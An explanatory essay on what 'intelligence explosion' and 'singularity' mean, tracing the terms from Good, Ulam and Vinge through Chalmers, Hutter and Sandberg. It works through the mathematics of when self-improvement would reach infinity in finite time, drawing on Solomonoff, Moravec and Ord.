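# Should an intelligence explosion be called a singularity, and where would it end?

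## What do "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level, because each generation of machines designs a better one. Many writers call the same event "the singularity", a word from mathematics and physics for a point where a quantity goes to infinity, or where a rule that held everywhere else breaks down. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present use in 1983. Since then people have used "singularity" for at least nine different ideas, some of which contradict each other, so it isn't obvious what someone who predicts or denies a singularity means.

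### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

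Good's argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about neurons, memory and meaning, and it doesn't explain why a machine that beats human designers could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010), roughly as follows. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are. M1 is a better designer than they are, so the best machine M1 can design is better than the best machine people can design. Since M1 is one of the machines people can design, M1 can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning applies to M2, which is a better designer than M1 and is itself something M1 could design. M2 can therefore design a more intelligent M3, and so on for as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

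The reasoning works like a mathematical induction. It implies that each machine will be more intelligent than the one before, without establishing by how much or after how long. Scores of 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, for example, keep rising but never reach 200. For an explosion, the gains must add up to something large, and the generation time (the time one trip around the loop takes) must be short. Good offered little on either point beyond a hunch about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

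The hunch was Good's answer to B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good also considered an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A line of successors and a single system that rebuilds itself are both cases of recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

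Chalmers also stated the argument more neatly, using labels that later writers adopted. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a general decision not to go ahead would be a defeater. Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support the last premise, the step from AI+ to AI++.

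Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. His premises would therefore still hold if AI took a working lifetime to go from human level to superintelligence. They also don't require intelligence to grow without end, because his version ends at a machine as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice, which is a very large but finite difference.

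All of this assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, including between machines and people. Chalmers states this assumption openly and proceeds as if some measure gave every system a score. If there is no such measure, AI+ and AI++ are undefined.

### How the word "singularity" came in

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, so that history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science, and it does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks, so the word may be von Neumann's or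 his own.

Ulam may have meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense, though he may just have wanted a grand term. On the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. An essential singularity is a point that no such extension can include, even if the function is allowed to take the value infinity there. Near that point, the function comes arbitrarily close to every number rather than tending to infinity. On that reading, Ulam was describing a point where extrapolation fails, and nothing has to grow without limit.

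Good made his argument without the word "singularity". Vinge joined the word to the idea in an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* includes a scan of the page.

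Vinge gave a longer statement ten years later, at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted both von Neumann and Good. Von Neumann seemed to him to be still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

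Vinge's event is also broader than Good's explosion, which involves only machines. In Vinge's version, the first superhuman mind might be a person. He listed four ways the event might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

The idea became popular later still. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits two books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from 1999 and 2005, and the internet communities that formed around the idea. By then, he notes, the annual Singularity Summits were drawing close to a thousand people. Kurzweil started from a historical pattern he named the law of accelerating returns, rather than from superhuman minds or the limits of prediction. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, explains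 how the law is supposed to work. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a process becomes more effective it attracts more resources, so the rate of growth itself grows. When a particular technology reaches its limits, a new one takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil extended such curves to arrive at a date for the singularity, which the Alignment Forum gives as 2045. Hutter calls him a master of producing exponential, double exponential and singular plots, but warns that one has to watch how the data were selected.

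By about 2010, "singularity" had been used in a remark about history, for an event that defeats prediction, and for a trend that allows prediction to within a few years. It had also become a synonym for Good's "intelligence explosion". In a paper also headed *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to a symposium on his article and began by defining "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" as one thing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity combined.

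### Speed is a different thing from intelligence

Part of the confusion comes from a second argument, about hardware, which people often conflate with Good's. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized it in a few lines in 1996, and both Chalmers and Hutter quote his version.

Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes engineers two years of work. Now suppose AI systems of human ability do the engineering, running on the same computers they are improving. The first doubling still takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, so mathematically, infinitely many doublings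 would fit into that time.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion, because the argument for it doesn't involve any mind becoming more intelligent. Vinge made the same point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He called a human-level mind running faster "weak superhumanity" and thought that strong superhumanity, whatever exactly that is, differs from it profoundly. Good, writing in the early 1960s, also did not expect raw speed to be enough. He guessed that computers would eventually send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a huge number of things in parallel, as the brain does.

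Conversely, intelligence could rise with no change in computing speed if each generation of designers found better methods for the same chips.

Chalmers gives an example that combines gains in speed and intelligence. Every two years of subjective work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, without end. Each generation takes half as much calendar time as the last, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and roughly a day and a half remains. Both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before the four years are over. This is a strict singularity, a point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite. It depends on the increasing speed. If each generation took two calendar years, the same 10% gains would be ordinary compound growth, and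 machines would be 21% more intelligent after four years. Chalmers immediately adds that, on accepted physics, nobody should expect the doublings to continue indefinitely.

Hutter uses "speed explosion" more broadly, for any rapid increase in computational resources. A planet filling up with computers would qualify, even if no single computer got faster.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

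How seriously to take the word "singularity" depends a good deal on the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, as a savings account does at a fixed rate of interest. The quantity grows without limit but is finite on every date. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before a fixed date, when the quantity becomes infinite. The speed explosion follows this pattern. Logistic growth begins almost exactly like exponential growth and then slows as it nears a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. Growth accelerates until the inflexion point, halfway up the curve, and then decelerates.

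All the quantities in the table below start at 1 and take about five years to double for the first time. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 20 | 16 | no meaningful value | 14 |
| 40 | 256 | no meaningful value | 72 |
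| 60 | 4,096 | no meaningful value | 98 |

At year 5 the columns agree to within a few hundredths. The exponential and the logistic are hard to tell apart for the whole first decade, but the exponential keeps growing forever, while the logistic reaches its inflexion point around year 33 and is nearly flat by year 60. The hyperbolic column stops because its formula gives no meaningful amount after year 10.

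Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes anything that doubles at regular intervals, without being hyperbolic. Kurzweil's law is an example. He holds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, and a quantity that grows this way still has a finite value on every date. A graph that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale therefore supports the claim that growth is faster than exponential, but not the claim that it will become infinite by a certain date.

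### What people have meant by the word

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in his own example. In the moderate sense, which he calls the core sense and uses throughout his article, it means an intelligence explosion by Good's recursive mechanism. This sense doesn't require a speed explosion, or that anything go to infinity.

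Hutter draws the lines elsewhere. A singularity, in his terminology, is an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. An intelligence explosion is rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level. He then needs a further term, "intelligence singularity", for infinite intelligence in finite time. (The word "observable" matters too, because what a biological onlooker can observe may differ from what a mind inside the process can.)

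Hutter says he essentially agrees with all of Chalmers's statements, but the two define "singularity" differently. If machines climbed from human level to AI++ in twenty years and then stopped at some physical limit, Chalmers would call that a singularity, while Hutter would call it an intelligence explosion without a singularity. Hutter does allow that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would reasonably approximate a singularity. A reader who assumed the word meant the same thing in both articles would wrongly think the two disagreed about whether a singularity will happen.

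Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted people into three schools based on what they argue, and described a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring as much change as their own past will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

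Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that every past advance came from human brains, and that once something more intelligent exists, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form of the claim, the future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you can't predict a chess computer's moves unless you play as well as it does.

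I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold the intelligence explosion view. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges to a superhuman level before it reaches physical limits.

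Yudkowsky observes that the core claims of these schools support each other, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the strong event horizon, under which no such prediction is possible. They also contradict the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old trend. One can consistently believe that change is speeding up, that superhuman minds would make the world very strange, and that they would build better minds, but not the strong versions of all three claims.

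Yudkowsky also says that Vinge's event horizon is the original meaning of "singularity". That fits the reason Vinge gives for choosing the word in his 1993 essay, which is that our models must be discarded. It fits the rest of the essay less well. Within a few paragraphs, Vinge writes of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which sounds like accelerating change, and of entities that create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, which is Good's loop. Sandberg remarks that even this founding text uses the term in several senses.

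Sandberg's own list is the longest, with nine meanings and one or two proponents for most of them. The last column of the table shows whether the event, under each of his definitions, requires any quantity to become infinite.

| Meaning | What happens | A proponent | Anything infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil | No |
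| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Flake | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute | No |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge | No |
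| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to their successors | Valentin Turchin | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth on a logistic curve stops accelerating and begins to slow | Theodore Modis | No, and it needs a finite ceiling |
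| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time | Frank Tipler, possibly | Yes |

Some of these are distinct even though they look like duplicates. For instance, the emergence of superintelligence does not require an explosion. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence increases by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. For a long time the machines are so far below human level that nobody notices their progress. Then they cross the rather narrow human range and keep improving. Observers would be startled, although progress had not accelerated. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly".

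Proponents of the complexity disaster fit historical data with curves that reach infinity at a finite date, but they don't believe in the infinity. In a passage Sandberg quotes, Johansen and Sornette write that singularities are always "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that don't exist in reality but foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is therefore a sign that the curve will soon stop applying.

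Another definition places the singularity at the inflexion point of a logistic curve, the moment when growth is fastest and starts to slow. This is nearly the opposite of infinite progress, because without an upper limit there would be no such moment. Yudkowsky found this definition in an old list of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He complained that a definition alone makes no argument, and that this one didn't explain why the moment should be interesting or what follows from it.

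Two people who pick the same row of the table can still have different events in mind. Sandberg notes that a singularity may be local, with one system or small group advancing much faster than the rest, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. It may happen on the time scale of computer operations or of human history. People also disagree about whether the important thing is the moment itself, its uniqueness, the process around it or the long trend behind it.

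He comments that "few, if any" consider the last row, infinite progress, plausible. This is his own judgement of the literature, and he reports no survey, but it agrees with what the people who define the term have written. Hutter, whose definition is as strict as any, thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Chalmers expects physics to cut his infinite sequence short, and Yudkowsky's explosion stops at physical limits.

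The one possible exception Sandberg names is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory describes a collapsing universe. Information in that universe becomes infinite at the final moment of the collapse, which arrives after a finite time as physicists measure it. But minds living through the collapse experience endless time before that moment, so they never reach the singularity, and there is no time after it.

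## When does self-improvement reach infinity in finite time?

Self-improvement reaches infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement happen before that date and their gains add up without limit. A small change to a model, such as a slightly different exponent, can determine whether it meets these conditions. For almost all of the time before that date, some processes that never reach infinity are far ahead of others that do.

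The speed explosion, whose ever-shorter doublings all fit into four years, meets both conditions. So does Chalmers's variant with 10% gains in intelligence. But infinitely many generations don't guarantee infinite intelligence. If each gain were half the size of the one before, all the generations would still fit into four years, yet intelligence would level off.

### Solomonoff's own equations

The sum of halving times is a later simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, instead used two equations, which describe a growing number of researchers rather than researchers who think faster. (Chalmers suggests calling this a "population explosion".) One quantity is the size of the computer science community, including both people and AI systems, where the human community counts as 1. The other is how much computing power a dollar buys.

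Solomonoff assumed that people spend a fixed sum on AI researchers every year, so the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. He also assumed that the price of computing, which he took to be halving every four years, falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. A community twice as large would therefore halve the price in two years. Combining the assumptions gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

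where c is the size of the community, R is the yearly spending and a is about 0.173, the value that matches a four-year halving time. The important part is c². A larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing then makes the community grow faster, so its size counts twice.

For any positive spending, c becomes infinite in a finite time. If R is 1, the yearly budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years. He got 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (Solving his equation gives slightly shorter times, about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

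Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He remarked that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weak assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Their fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. As for technologies nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

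Going by hardware prices alone, he estimated that the process could start about forty years after he wrote, and that a budget of ten million dollars a year would bring the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. "Though infinity is a bit high", he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, however, the community reaches ten times its starting size only about fourteen months before the infinity point, and a hundred times about six weeks before it. Most of this hundredfold growth therefore comes at the very end, where he trusted the equation least.

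### An exponent of 1 is the border

Many recent models put the whole feedback loop into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k sets the general pace, and r describes how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is ½, it grows with the square of time. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, and the result is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth, and A becomes infinite after a time of

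A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

where A₀ is the starting level.

The border is at r = 1 because of how the time per doubling changes. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. With r = 1.1, each takes about 93% as long as the one before. This speed-up is much gentler, but times that shrink by a fixed percentage always have a finite sum. With r = 1, all doublings take the same time, and with r = 0.9, each takes about 7% longer than the last, so in both cases infinitely many doublings would take forever.

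The table shows how capability grows from a starting level of 1 when k is 0.5 a year.

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |
| 19 | 795 | 13,360 | 10 trillion | no meaningful value |
| 20 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite | no meaningful value |

After two years, r = 1.1 gives 2.87 and r = 1 gives 2.72, a difference of about 5%. But growth with r = 1.1 reaches infinity in year 20, while growth with r = 1 never does. Changing k would change when growth reaches infinity, but not whether it does. With k = 1, r = 1.1 would reach infinity in year 10.

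The roboticist Hans Moravec examined the same boundary in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. He then moved the exponent closer to 1 and found that the date of the singularity recedes further into the future "but never actually goes away" until the exponent is exactly 1.

No real process will follow a power law exactly, but Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that growth reaches infinity in finite time if it stays at or above some power law with an exponent greater than 1. The formula for the infinite date then gives the latest possible date. Growth that stays at or below a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, with a bounded k, can't reach infinity in finite time. The paper's definition of a singularity is a bit broader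 than the usual one, because it also includes cases where capability approaches a finite threshold while its rate of growth becomes infinite. A process could therefore be singular by this definition and end at a modest level.

Some economists have rejected exponents above 1 because of the infinity. Sandberg describes a model whose makers required that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only r = 1 satisfies both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that a simple model need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as marking the theories' limits rather than as reasons to discard them.

 

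In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects self-improvement to actually reach infinity. In his view, something missing from the model must become dominant before the date at which the model reaches infinity.

### Where an exponent above 1 could come from

An exponent above 1 can arise even when no single step in a process has one. Sandberg's example is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of human history. In that model, technology improves in proportion to the number of people and to the technology they already have, and better technology supports a larger population. Together, these effects make population grow in proportion to its own square, which is r = 2. Kremer found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population over a very long stretch of history. Since about 1970, however, population has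 fallen away from the hyperbolic curve, well before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

Economists who study research and development usually start from a less explosive model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and which goes by the name of semi-endogenous growth theory. Its central equation, as Ord presents it, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and stands for researchers stepping on each other's toes: twice as many people working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is positive and stands for fishing out, meaning that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a constant number of researchers, technology in this model can't even grow exponentially. Jones's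 explanation for the exponential growth of the past was that the number of researchers had been growing exponentially too.

AI changes this because software researchers run on computers. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) let A stand for the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as a person. If C is the amount of computing power, the number of researchers is C times A, since AI systems that are twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L, and holding C fixed, turns Jones's equation back into the power law with

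r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. To take made-up numbers, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and efficiency becomes infinite on a finite date. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays at the human level. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. But it doesn't model a rise in intelligence, which is harder to do.

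The value of λ is also open to argument. In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff guessed that increasing a machine's processing capacity would increase its scientific output by a much larger factor, which in Jones's notation means a λ above 1. His reason was that human scientists can only share ideas through speech and writing, whereas the parts of a large machine would have rapid access to each other "in all conceivable detail". He offered no measurements, but because his argument rests on a difference between machines and people, evidence about human laboratories doesn't settle the question.

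The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis "rests on implausible growth assumptions". The hypothesis is that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That doesn't require r to be above 1, because exponential growth with a short doubling time would be enough. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out infinity in this model, but refuting the hypothesis also requires showing that growth would be slow.

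### Faster than exponential, with no infinite date

In the power-law model, all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), which gives the rate of growth at each level of capability, and asks how long capability takes to reach infinity.

The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of growth at that level. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level to infinity gives

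∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, its value is the time until A becomes infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth must also be positive at every level, since A would stop growing at the first level where f(A) is zero. For super-exponential growth, it is enough that f(A) divided by A eventually exceeds every constant.

The standard example of the gap between these conditions is f(A) = A log A. Under this rule, A squares itself in every equal interval of time. Starting at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4.3 billion, and after ten intervals it has more than 300 digits. A eventually outgrows any exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Its successive doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which shrink towards zero but have a sum that grows without limit. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A(log A)², the doubling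 times shrink roughly like 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on. These have a finite sum, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already named the two outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. A power law with r above 1 gives a type II explosion, while A log A gives type I.

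In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that every fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. He then weakened the assumption, calling it "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and there is still a singularity. If total computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

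In a 2003 note, Moravec found the border between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. If x is the growing quantity, a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential without a singularity, while x(1 + log x)² gives a singularity at time 1. At time 0.9, the double exponential has reached about 4.3 and the singular process about 8,100. He also found that multiplying the first rate by the logarithm of the logarithm, then the logarithm of that, and so on, never causes a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does.

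Moravec discussed these equations that year with Vinge and Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued against a mathematical singularity. In the passage Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify theoretically why knowledge should grow as its own size raised to a power above 1. A logarithm seemed more reasonable to him. He argued that the internet's value to each of its n users grows only as log n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord also quotes him as saying that he couldn't easily explain how a finite world would produce unlimited knowledge or computation.

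Kurzweil's example is about the value of a network to its users, which isn't obviously the same as the productivity of research. Ord, who thought of a similar justification before finding Kurzweil's, applies it directly to research. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from each other, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. But Ord admits that any duplicated work ("stepping on toes") or depletion of easy ideas ("fishing out") could easily push growth out of this narrow zone. Sandberg objects to Kurzweil's earlier model of accelerating returns, which gets a double exponential by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, which seems likely, the model would have a singularity.

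The processes that do reach infinity also vary widely. Ord calls them all "singular growth" because only some follow a hyperbola. If f(A) is e^A, for example, A can be 0 one year before the infinite date, 6.9 about nine hours before, and only 13.8 half a minute before. A model can therefore have a strict singularity and still predict almost nothing remarkable until just before it.

### Every loop takes time

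The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in capability immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. That delay is short enough to ignore, but the months or years it takes to develop an AI system are too long to leave out.

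If every loop takes the same time, no process can reach infinity on a finite date, because only finitely many loops fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if each loop adds A² to A, starting from 1 with one loop a year, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million in year five. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A is finite in every year, whereas the continuous version of the rule becomes infinite after one unit of time. A also stays finite if the loops vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

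So for an infinite date the generation time itself has to shrink. Ord borrows that term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His singularity theorem states exactly what it takes. When growth happens in discrete loops, capability becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if

- the generation times have a finite sum, which he calls the Zeno condition, and
- the gains have an infinite sum, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

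If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many loops are complete by any date, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never passes that total, however many loops there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many loops finish before a fixed date and carry capability past every finite level.

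Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Gains of one point per loop are enough if the generation times add up to a finite total, but if they don't, no gains are large enough. By Ord's account, Moravec realised in his work on chip speeds that Moore's law doesn't have to be exponential for a speed explosion. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink like 1, ¼, ⅑, and there is a singularity. If it is only n times as fast, they shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, which is too slow for a singularity.

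Ord illustrates how sharp the border is with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second, slower-growing process has a singularity, and it is more than 100 years away. If both start at 1, then after four loops, a little over two years in, the first has reached a number with more than 600 digits, while the second is at about 3. Even in year 100, the second is only a little above 500. The theorem sorts processes by whether they ever reach infinity, which can be a terrible guide to how large they get in the meantime.

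It's easy to confuse generation time with doubling time. In the example that adds A² once a year, capability doubles about eleven times during the fifth year and about twice as many times during the sixth. The doubling time falls towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, so capability stays finite at every date. A falling doubling time indicates only that growth is super-exponential.

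Ord gets the same result without counting improvement in steps, using a continuous equation in which the current growth rate depends on how capable the systems were some fixed time ago. If the delay is a month, growth during any one month depends only on capability levels from earlier months, which were all finite, so capability is still finite at the end of the month.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink to zero, though this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing better training methods takes months. Rewriting the software scaffold around a model can take seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 work he discusses, considered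 AI systems that keep shortening the training time of their successors, but didn't suggest that this could continue forever. For generation times to shrink to zero, a complete loop of useful improvement would have to fit into a second, then a microsecond, and so on without end.

If Ord is right about this, super-exponential growth without a singularity can occur under much broader conditions than in the continuous models, where it required a function in the narrow gap around A log A. With loops of a fixed length, it occurs whenever the gain per loop grows more than proportionally to A.

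### Solomonoff's doublings with a one-month floor

Suppose again that in the speed explosion the first doubling of computing speed takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but add a minimum generation time, so that no doubling can take less than a month. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and represents whatever part of the work faster designers can't speed up, such as manufacturing a chip.

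The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so they are complete by month 46.5. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. The table gives computing speed as a multiple of the starting speed.

| Month | With a one-month floor | Without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 47.9 | 64 | 256 |
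| 48 | 64 | infinite |
| 53.5 | 4,096 | no meaningful value |
| 60 | 262,144 | no meaningful value |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. At month 48, speed reaches infinity in the original model, while in the version with the floor it has just doubled for the sixth time. From then on, speed in the version with the floor grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year, and by month 60 it has doubled 18 times.

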